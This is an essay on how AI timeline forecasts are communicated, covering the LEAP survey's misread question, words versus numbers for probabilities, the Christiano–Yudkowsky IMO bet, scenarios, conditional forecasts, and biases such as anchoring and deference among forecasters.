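Organisers can also make a mistake when they put the calculated result into words. In 2025 the first report on LEAP presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

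LEAP's organisers asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability, and the two can be very different. In an election example from the Pew Research Center, the same projection can be stated as 55% of the vote, give or take two points, or as an 87% chance of winning.

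Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through it. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90 out of 100 panelists to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20 to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average number of votes she should expect is

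0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36.

She believes rapid progress has a 23% chance, but her best answer to LEAP's question is 36%. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

A reader can run the same calculation backwards from the published figure. A panelist who answered 23% and shared her opinion of the panel would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Another could be certain that progress won't be rapid and expect 23 out of 100 colleagues to misjudge it. A third, who trusts the panel completely, might believe the chance is 23%. A reader can't tell from the answers alone which of these beliefs the experts held.

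It's also unclear whether panelists answered the question they were asked. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and the organisers described it incorrectly twice. The main text presented the answers as the probability of the scenario, and a footnote presented them as the probability that panelists would choose it. David Mathers, a forecaster who took part, said he had misread the question too. titotal suspects that many others did the same, and concludes that nobody can now be sure how to interpret the result.

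The organisers asked about the panel because its votes can be counted, so the answers can be scored even if people in 2030 still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute added that if a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to hear what he expects his colleagues to say. A commenter pointed out that researchers often ask about other people's views to get more honest answers. These are good reasons to include such a question, but as titotal replied, one question can't separate a person's expectations about AI from their opinion of the panel.

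Karger also argued that the error was slight, because it affected one question out of 18 and the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. He was right about the report as a whole, and titotal agreed that the other results stood. But the error was significant for anyone who had read that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Only a handful of the questions dealt with AI progress in general, and this was the one people were most likely to quote on its own.

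The organisers corrected the report in three places and changed their online summary. The text now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it doesn't correct the answers of people who misread the question. It also doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Panelists had to divide their predictions among three scenarios, and even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less progress than that could still predict votes for "slow" as the closest match, but readers couldn't tell that the panelist thought the slow scenario was too fast.

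titotal suggests asking several questions instead: how likely each scenario is, how likely the panel is to choose each one most often, and what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The first shows what a panelist believes, and the others can be scored. LEAP's 2026 question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists does ask for a probability, but the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

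### What to print beside a curve

Most of this would fit in a caption. For the 2023 survey, it might read:

Each curve shows the mean of the researchers' individual probabilities. Among 1,714 researchers, the mean chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people is 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Among 774 researchers asked the same about every occupation, it is 20% by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. Researchers disagreed widely. When they were asked directly about tasks by 2043, the middle 70% gave answers from 4% to 75%.

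The caption gives three points on each curve, so readers don't have to reduce the curve to a single year, and it includes the inconvenient second question. The graph should show the range of individual curves, and if it also shows a confidence interval, a label should explain the difference. Beside the graph, the publisher should print the exact question, a table of the raw answers to each wording, and the number of people who answered "never". It should also print the years when the curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80% under at least one other way of combining the answers. Readers could then see which features of the curve come from the respondents' answers and which come from the analyst's choices.

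Organisers who survey different groups should publish a separate result for each. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. It reports a median answer of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. LEAP started with about 1,400 members of the public, just over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, so a single curve pooling all their answers would mostly have shown the public's views.

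The data and code should be public as well. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed. Until Adamczewski rewrote ESPAI's code, anyone who wanted to reproduce its curves had to run a collection of files by hand in an undocumented order. Even small changes to the code or data can alter the headline result. The 2022 survey's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2059 to 2060 after Grace and colleagues adjusted the code and cleaned the data again.

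## Whether words, numbers or reasons best show what a forecaster thinks

Even a well-captioned curve shows readers how likely researchers consider AGI by 2040 but very little about why. Percentages work well if a forecaster wants to communicate that likelihood, but a written explanation is better for conveying the picture of AI progress behind it. People who argue about whether forecasters should publish numbers often don't say which of the two they want to learn.

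### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65–35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 80–20 against an attack to 80–20 in favour.

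The answers from Kent's colleagues may have shaken him more than the official's did. They had worked on the draft together and agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely. If each of them had written down a percentage before the meeting, they would have seen the disagreement at once, even if all the percentages were poor, so Yudkowsky's worry about bad numbers doesn't apply to this benefit.

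A similar misunderstanding may have contributed to the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the US military chiefs put the plan's chances at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote their report expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. A footnote in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) adds that in 1977 the general was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures. Yudkowsky also wrote "a fair chance" in his tweet about children living to see kindergarten. If he too meant roughly 30%, his median was earlier than late 2028, the date his critic inferred.

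People agree more on the meaning of some expressions than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. For "possible", Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Interpretations also depend on the event. Most people thought that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded more likely than "a good chance" of rain. If this carries over to AI, "a good chance of AGI by 2030" will mean different things to people who dread AGI and people who don't.

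### Defining the words

Kent's remedy was a table of definitions. He first listed eleven expressions and attached odds to each, then saw that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. His second version had five bands between certainty and impossibility:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
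| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent's table has no expression for something a forecaster thinks is 15% likely. Some of his colleagues wanted to print the table inside the back cover of every estimate. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's defined meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

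Climate scientists later tried the same remedy on a much larger scale. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) define "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, and define other terms similarly. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Their answers differed from the official definitions even when they could consult them. A larger study in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that readers again placed the terms closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

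A forecaster can use a word and put a number next to it. Redwood Research, for example, calls Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 "very unlikely", then gives its own probability of around 6% and the definition of powerful AI it is using.

### How much accuracy words cost

Forecasters can express probabilities about as accurately in words as in numbers if each word keeps the meaning they gave it. In 1993 Thomas Wallsten, Budescu and Rami Zwick compared probability judgements made in percentages with judgements made in words. Before making the verbal judgements, each participant chose a small set of phrases and stated what each one meant to them as a number. Accuracy was virtually identical in the two forms, though participants were somewhat more overconfident when using words and chose the middle of the scale more often when using numbers.

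This is some evidence against the fear that turning an intuition into a number makes it worse, since people who answered in percentages should then have done worse. The evidence isn't strong, because someone who has already assigned a number to each phrase has done part of the work of giving a percentage. The experiment can't show what happens to an intuition that someone has never expressed as a phrase or a percentage.

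Friedman and colleagues measured a different problem, the accuracy lost when forecasters have only a few terms to choose from. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts from a tournament on world politics, sorted them into categories like those that analysts use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and scored the results again. On the scale that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, for example, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so a forecast of 6% becomes 12.5%. If 6% was the right probability, the expected squared error rises from 0.056 to 0.061. The next table, from the summary by Mellers and colleagues, gives the average results for seven categories of unequal width, like those on the agencies' scale. A lower score means a smaller error.

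| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% |

Most people lost almost no accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most. The median superforecaster lost only 1.7%, so a minority of them probably account for much of the group's average loss. Superforecasters lost more with seven equal categories, an average of 10.4%. Forecasters who made finer distinctions also tended to have more practice and training in probability, while education and numeracy made no difference. Mellers and colleagues therefore think people can learn to be more precise.

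In one respect, the study understates how much information is lost by using words. A computer did the rounding, so nobody misunderstood a term, and a reader in Kennedy's position would lose a good deal more. But the study doesn't justify fine distinctions in AGI forecasts, because its participants had answered many questions and seen how they turned out. Changing a superforecaster's 6% on next year's election to 12% may lose real information, but nobody has shown that changing anyone's 43% for AGI by 2040 to 50% would.

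Forecasters avoid numbers even though giving them takes little extra effort and prevents many misunderstandings. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found part of the explanation in a 1990 experiment in which basketball experts described the chances of various events in upcoming games and other people used the descriptions to evaluate bets. Most of the experts preferred to give their opinions in words, while most of the people relying on them preferred numbers. The same person can easily prefer words when giving a forecast and numbers when using one. Saying "fairly likely" saves effort and can't be far wrong, but a person placing a bet needs to know whether it means 55% or 85%.

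Most published forecasts use words instead of numbers. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* scores such forecasts by inferring the probability that the words imply, but a wrong inference can make a good forecaster look bad or a bad one look good.

### What words can add

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to give different advice. In a 1999 study by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, some people read that there was "some possibility" a migraine treatment would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" it would. Both phrases corresponded to a probability of roughly 30%, but about nine in ten people recommended the treatment after reading "some possibility", and only about a third did after reading "quite uncertain".

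Verbal expressions of probability have what Teigen and Brun call a direction. "There is a chance of AGI by 2030" leads readers to think of reasons it could happen, while "AGI by 2030 is doubtful" leads them to think of obstacles. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 25% could honestly write either. Direction can be useful, because a forecaster often knows what the audience believes and wants to correct it, but it also makes it easy to persuade people without committing to anything. Numbers don't entirely prevent this, since "only 25%" and "as much as 25%" point in opposite directions, but readers can ignore the wording around the number.

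A better argument for words is that a percentage can make weak evidence look strong. Although Kent sided with the "mathematicians", he wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose likelihood nobody could estimate. An analyst could then warn that the other side might lengthen a runway, so that the reader would make contingency plans, without pretending to know the odds. Kent therefore banned phrases like "distinct possibility", which imply odds that the writer can't support. He also warned that readers would stop paying attention if analysts used "possible" for trivial matters.

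The rule works when readers only need to be reminded of something. It works less well for AGI, because almost everyone interested in the subject already accepts that AGI by 2035 is possible and is trying to decide how much to do about it. Even a wide range of probabilities would help them more than a reminder that it is possible.

Very small probabilities are a harder case. In a forum discussion, one sceptic about near-term AGI said they had at first resisted giving any odds, but found that vagueness made their view harder to get across. "Extremely unlikely" could mean 5%, which is the chance of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die. But the sceptic didn't fully trust small numbers either. Within a week they had cut their figure for near-term AGI to a fifth of what it had been. Their view of AI hadn't changed, but they had decided that the first figure expressed it badly. They were also unsure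 whether someone else with the same intuition would choose the same number or one a hundred times higher or lower.

The sceptic instead compared AGI with other implausible events, saying that near-term AGI was less likely than a particular minor-party candidate winning the next American presidential election, and that widely deployed superintelligence by the end of 2030 was less likely than President Kennedy secretly being alive. These comparisons give readers a rough size for the probability without implying that it is accurate to within a factor of five. As the sceptic admitted, they fail if readers disagree about the candidate's chances. Others can also repeat them inaccurately. One participant in a related discussion said the sceptic had given AGI by 2032 a chance of under 1 in 100,000, but the sceptic had said less than 1 in 10,000, and about a more demanding scenario.

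Comparisons work best with events whose frequency is known, like being struck by lightning. Using them is similar to asking for odds with reference examples, the format in which the public's estimates of extinction risk fell so sharply. A forecaster who thinks an event is very unlikely can give both a number and a comparison, for instance "about 1 in a million, or roughly my chance of being struck by lightning in the next year". Words alone work worst for very small probabilities, because a phrase like "almost certainly not" can mean anything from one in ten to one in a million.

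### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Readers may learn very little about a forecaster's theory from a number, even if it communicates the likelihood perfectly. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fairly continuously, with large effects on the economy before it becomes powerful enough to escape human control, while Yudkowsky thinks progress could be abrupt, with little warning in the economic data. In their 2021 debates, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed even about past progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had been, and asked him what he thought a graph of chess programs' strength over time would look like.

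Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they differed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked credibility instead of money (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. In a later note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano added that the AI would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems, that partly correct solutions would earn nothing, and that nobody could adjust the AI after seeing the problems.

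On the intelligence agencies' scale, both 8% and 16% are "very unlikely", so in words there would have been no bet. But even the exact numbers were close for two people who disagreed so much. If an AI won gold, anyone who had trusted both men equally should have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much, because

16% / 8% = 2.

If no AI won, the shift towards Christiano would have been tiny:

92% / 84% ≈ 1.1.

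Christiano called these one bit and an eighth of a bit of credit, where one bit means a doubling of the odds. One commenter thought one bit was far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed that nobody had to follow the formula.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. It solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. IMO coordinators graded its solutions. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score. A comment on the original bet says that Christiano confirmed the result and that the market resolved to "yes".

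The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but it's hard to say what it implies for his theory. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It revealed little about whether progress is continuous in areas with heavy investment, because few companies had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. His own estimate had also moved from 4% to 8% within a few days, a change at least as large as the gap between the two theories' predictions. He made that change without any news about AI, after looking at old IMO papers and seeing how often four correct solutions were enough for gold.

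The medal was also weaker evidence about AI than it seemed. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that a gold would mean very different things depending on that year's problems. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, while the sixth, which no system solved, was among the hardest since 2000. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The sixth was the hardest by the rule he had set, so the result was consistent with that forecast.

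Two comments on the bet show how little readers can learn about a forecaster's reasoning from a number. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side but thought his own reasons were different. Another gave a 30% chance and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. By the same arithmetic, this second commenter should gain almost as much on Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky gained on Christiano, though nobody knows what theory his success supports.

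Christiano's reasons were more informative than his number. In his note on the market, written before the 2025 contest, he said his main worry had been that a traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in an easy year. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. The winning systems were language models writing ordinary mathematical prose, which was not the route he had emphasised, but they failed on the kind of problem he had named. A reader who saw only his "8%" would have counted him wrong without learning which part of his reasoning to revise.

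### The reasons LEAP's panelists gave

LEAP asked its panelists to give numbers and explain their answers, and its first report included some of the explanations. In two of these, panelists defended the "moderate" scenario for 2030. One wrote that if METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do continues, AI will be able to handle software tasks that take people weeks or months, and that this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". The other thought the moderate scenario was "completely achievable even today" if companies properly integrated the latest systems, but was less sure about the scenario's robots.

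The report doesn't link these comments to figures, but suppose both panelists predicted that 50% of the panel would choose "moderate". Their answers would count the same in the average, even though one expects several more years of rapid technical progress and the other thinks most of the technology already exists but businesses have yet to adopt it. If technical progress stopped tomorrow, the first panelist would have to abandon the forecast, while the second could keep most of it. They may also have read the scenario's description differently and so answered different questions.

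The sceptic who compared AGI to implausible events called these explanations the main attraction of the report. The sceptic didn't regard METR's trend as significant evidence about AGI, so the first comment showed exactly where the sceptic and the commenter disagreed. The second was so far from the sceptic's view that the sceptic couldn't tell whether its author had misread the scenario or saw today's AI completely differently. A follow-up question would have settled that, so the sceptic wanted researchers to hold long, open-ended interviews with experts.

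Reasons also have weaknesses. A forecaster who says "if the trends hold" hasn't said how likely they are to hold, so readers still need a probability. Interviewing hundreds of panelists would be expensive, and there is no accepted way to average interviews. People may also list reasons that had little to do with their judgement, as the students seem to have done when they explained their taste in jam. Writing down the number before explaining it keeps the explanation from changing the number, but the explanation may still be a rationalisation.

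### Scenarios

A scenario shows how the forecaster's reasons fit together. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI progress from 2022 to 2026. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote each later year as if the earlier accounts had come true. He presented the result as the most plausible story he could tell at that level of detail. Writing year by year makes a forecaster work out the consequences of each prediction. Someone who predicts huge chatbots in one year has to decide what people will use them for in the next, and a reader can object to that step while accepting the ones before it.

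The most plausible detailed story is still improbable. If each year's account has a 70% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are right is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Readers tend to mistakenly find a story more believable when it has more detail. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was a special case of the first group's.

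Scenarios therefore communicate an expected order of events better than they communicate how likely something is. Yudkowsky and Christiano might have shown their disagreement more clearly with two short scenarios than with 8% and 16%. In the comments on the bet, Yudkowsky listed things he considered more likely on Christiano's picture than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but a bet on that was awkward to settle because Yudkowsky could win it only when the end of the world was visibly close. A scenario can include the events on which two theories differ most, even when no bet on them could ever pay out.

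### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. With a few of them, a forecaster can show part of their model of AI progress in numbers. For example, two people might both give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and both give a 50% chance that today's methods will keep improving at their current rate until 2029, but disagree about how much the first depends on the second. Their conditional forecasts would show that disagreement.

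| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 if the methods keep improving | 70% | 45% |
| AGI by 2035 if they don't | 10% | 35% |
| AGI by 2035 overall | 40% | 40% |

The first forecaster's timeline depends almost entirely on today's methods. The second apparently expects AGI to come from other methods, or doesn't think the next few years will be very informative. Readers couldn't have guessed this difference from the 40% that both gave, and the two should have very different forecasts by 2029.

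Christiano published forecasts of this kind alongside the IMO bet. He gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 and said that an IMO gold might raise it to about 40%. He also said that it might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These figures imply what he should have believed if no AI had won. His overall probability has to be the average of the two cases, weighted by his 8% chance of a gold:

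25% = 8% × 40% + 92% × *x*, so *x* ≈ 24%.

Another four years without a gold medal would hardly have changed his timeline, because he already expected that. Readers can see from the two conditional figures that he thought the contest would be informative only if an AI succeeded. He had also said in advance that he would change his estimate less if an AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened, so the contest alone should have left his probability between 25% and 40%.

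In the debate that led to the bet, Christiano described in words how his confidence would respond to other news. It would fall as AI's results got closer to an IMO gold. It might rise if companies increased their spending from $1 million to $1 billion and still didn't come close, since the easy gains would be gone. This gives readers a fair idea of his model and lets them check whether he later changes his mind in the way he said he would. Redwood Research wished for the same reason that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions about what AI could do before early 2027.

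Forecasters can also multiply a long chain of conditional probabilities. Writing out the steps lets readers criticize each one. When one forecaster included a factor of 0.7 for the risk of war, Christiano objected that war was a consideration that lengthens timelines, not a separate event on the way to AGI, and that a list including it should also include considerations that shorten them. Removing the factor raises the final probability by 43%.

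Chains of probabilities are risky for the same reason that detailed scenarios are improbable. Ten steps that each sound fairly likely, at 70%, have a combined probability of less than 3%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* builds its forecast from such a list, and a commenter suspected it of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. By listing enough stages, a person can make almost anything look improbable, including things that do happen, because there may be several ways to reach a stage and some stages may not be necessary. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which people find hard to keep in mind. For example, if developers have solved the hardest scientific problems, investors will probably be more willing to pay for chips than they are today. A forecaster can guard against this by also estimating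 the final probability directly, before multiplying, and publishing both figures if they differ.

A few conditional forecasts about events in the next year or two are usually more useful than a long chain. They are easier to think about, and readers soon find out which condition has come true. Forecasts with distant or unlikely conditions may never be tested. For example, a forecast of what would follow an international ban on large training runs can't be scored if no ban happens. A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster thinks the condition causes the outcome. A forecaster may give AGI by 2035 a higher probability if governments regulate AI heavily because they expect governments to act when AGI is visibly close, not because they think regulation speeds up AI.

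## What naming a year does to readers and to the forecaster

A year is easier to repeat in conversation than a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project put one in the title of *AI 2027*, so even people who never opened the scenario learned its date. Some of them assumed the authors expected AGI by then. People can give a published year more weight than its evidence deserves for several reasons, but psychologists have studied most of these using elections, sports and murder trials rather than AI.

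### What people hear in "four years"

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes the simplest way that naming a year can mislead readers. His example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

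In March 2026, when the median was four years away, Ord thought almost everyone who heard "four years" would understand it as between three and five. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance to the whole of the next presidential term, from January 2029 to January 2033, which includes that entire window. So anyone who planned for three to five years would be relying on an outcome that Kokotajlo considered at least 65% likely not to happen.

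Ord suggests that a smart policymaker who understood the whole curve would say the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. He admits that this undersells the forecast, and it does so by a lot, since Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033. In a forum reply, Ord proposed a better summary, which is that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is short enough for a minister to remember and still includes two points on a curve.

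*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists discarding the error bars among fourteen mistakes Ord often sees. Ord says that academics may hope people read a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He is relying on experience, as nobody seems to have surveyed readers about it.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In a demonstration from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The participants had no reason to think the number on the wheel was relevant, but their median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

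It is harder to say what counts as a bias with AI dates, because a forecaster who has studied the subject for years knows something about it. A reader who moves their own estimate from 2050 to 2040 after hearing "2027" may be anchoring on that number or learning from the forecaster.

The closest evidence from the field comes from two 2021 surveys of overlapping sets of AI safety researchers, which asked about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI rather than about dates. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, ran one of them and let people enter any probability. The median for one of his questions was 30%. The other survey offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Its median was 10%, even though its question covered more kinds of catastrophe. Bensinger suspected that the list made low answers look normal. His survey included more of his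 own colleagues, but removing them and everyone who gave no affiliation only lowered his median to 26%. The surveys differed in several other ways, so the result is consistent with anchoring but doesn't show that it happened.

### Imagining an outcome

A vivid date may also seem likely because it is easy to picture. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports experiments with 877 people showing that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something else makes the examples memorable, such as a well-written story.

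Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain an outcome, and thought the explanation made it seem more likely by supplying causes. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked students only to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory.

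Derek Koehler reviewed both kinds of study in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person temporarily assumes it is true and checks how well it fits the evidence, and some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards. If he is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect, including reading or writing a scenario about 2027. The year-by-year method that Kokotajlo used for *What 2026 Looks Like* may therefore make a forecaster more confident in the story as well as more careful about it.

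Koehler's account also suggests that treating another outcome as true could reduce the bias. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that the bias shrank when people also explained a plausible alternative. A forecaster could therefore publish a second, equally detailed scenario in which AGI arrives in 2040.

How easily people can imagine an event may matter most when the event is unlikely. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. They gave more weight to his claim that the match was a coincidence when the description made it easy to imagine other people matching, though the probability of a coincidence could be tiny either way. A 10% chance of AGI within two years may likewise feel larger to someone who has read a month-by-month account of how those years could go.

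### Detail makes a story more convincing

The previous section's experiment with professional forecasters gives some idea of the size of the effect. The geometric mean probability was 0.14% for a break in diplomatic relations alone and 0.47%, more than three times as much, for an invasion of Poland followed by a break. Expertise doesn't seem to protect much against the effect.

*AI 2027* includes details that its authors knew were improbable. Eli Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely version of the main developments, such as timing and government involvement, then had to fill in many other details. For instance, they forced themselves to specify the goals that the AI would end up with, though he put the chance of those particular goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, Scott Alexander described the scenario's pace as about the 80th percentile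 of speed, meaning there was roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. If goals and pace are independent, the chance of getting both right is only 2–4%, before counting any other detail.

Applying these findings to AI dates is extrapolation. The participants judged a single event soon after imagining it, while a reader who spends an hour with a scenario has time to notice weak steps. titotal examined the forecasts behind *AI 2027* closely enough that the authors conceded several mistakes. Researchers could test the effect by randomly assigning readers to a scenario, the same scenario with its dates moved four years later, or only a table of probabilities, then asking everyone for a median date a month afterwards. If the medians of the two scenario groups differed by close to four years, the stated date would be influencing readers much more than it should.

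### Five forecasters and one estimate

Readers can also give a year more weight because several people seem to have reached it independently. Suppose a forecaster called Ana studies the question for a year and settles on a median of 2030. Four colleagues read her work, decide that she knows more than they do, and publish 2030 as well. A reader sees five experts who agree, even though four of them adopted Ana's estimate.

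Suppose that a forecaster who works alone is typically wrong by about ten years (a standard deviation of 10). If all five had worked alone, the typical error of their average would have been

10 / √5 ≈ 4.5 years.

Since four of them copied Ana, it is still ten years. Now a sixth forecaster, who worked alone, publishes 2050. The average of the six published medians is about 2033, but only two people made their own estimates, and their average is 2040. If Ana later changes her mind and the others follow, it will look as though five experts have reacted to the news.

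Partial copying does nearly as much damage. When the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, which is fewer than two.

The four colleagues may have done nothing wrong by copying Ana's estimate. If she really is the best forecaster, each of them has improved their own estimate. The harm comes when they publish it without saying where it came from, which they may find hard to do. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* tried to give a distribution without deference but couldn't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he had formed them by talking to so many people.

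The direct evidence that AI forecasters defer to one another consists of a few admissions. Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. Deference can also push dates later. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that the extra coding speed they get from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher whose sense was that the doubling takes longer.

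In the same update, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore some evidence, but weaker than if three independent forecasters had reached the same answer.

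Deference probably explains little of what AI researchers in general believe, because the answers to AI Impacts' surveys are far too spread out for most respondents to have copied the same person. Deference is a more serious problem in a small group whose members work together and whose dates are the ones newspapers print.

### The medians behind *AI 2027*

The authors later published a history of their forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives some of their medians for AGI.

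| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, the two men's medians were 2028 and 2031, though 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode. A co-author later explained in a forum discussion that Kokotajlo had the final say because the scenario was supposed to represent his view. He thought any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable as long as the authors were open about it. His critic found it "a bit disingenuous" to choose the mode rather than a median, and would have set the story between 2028 and 2030.

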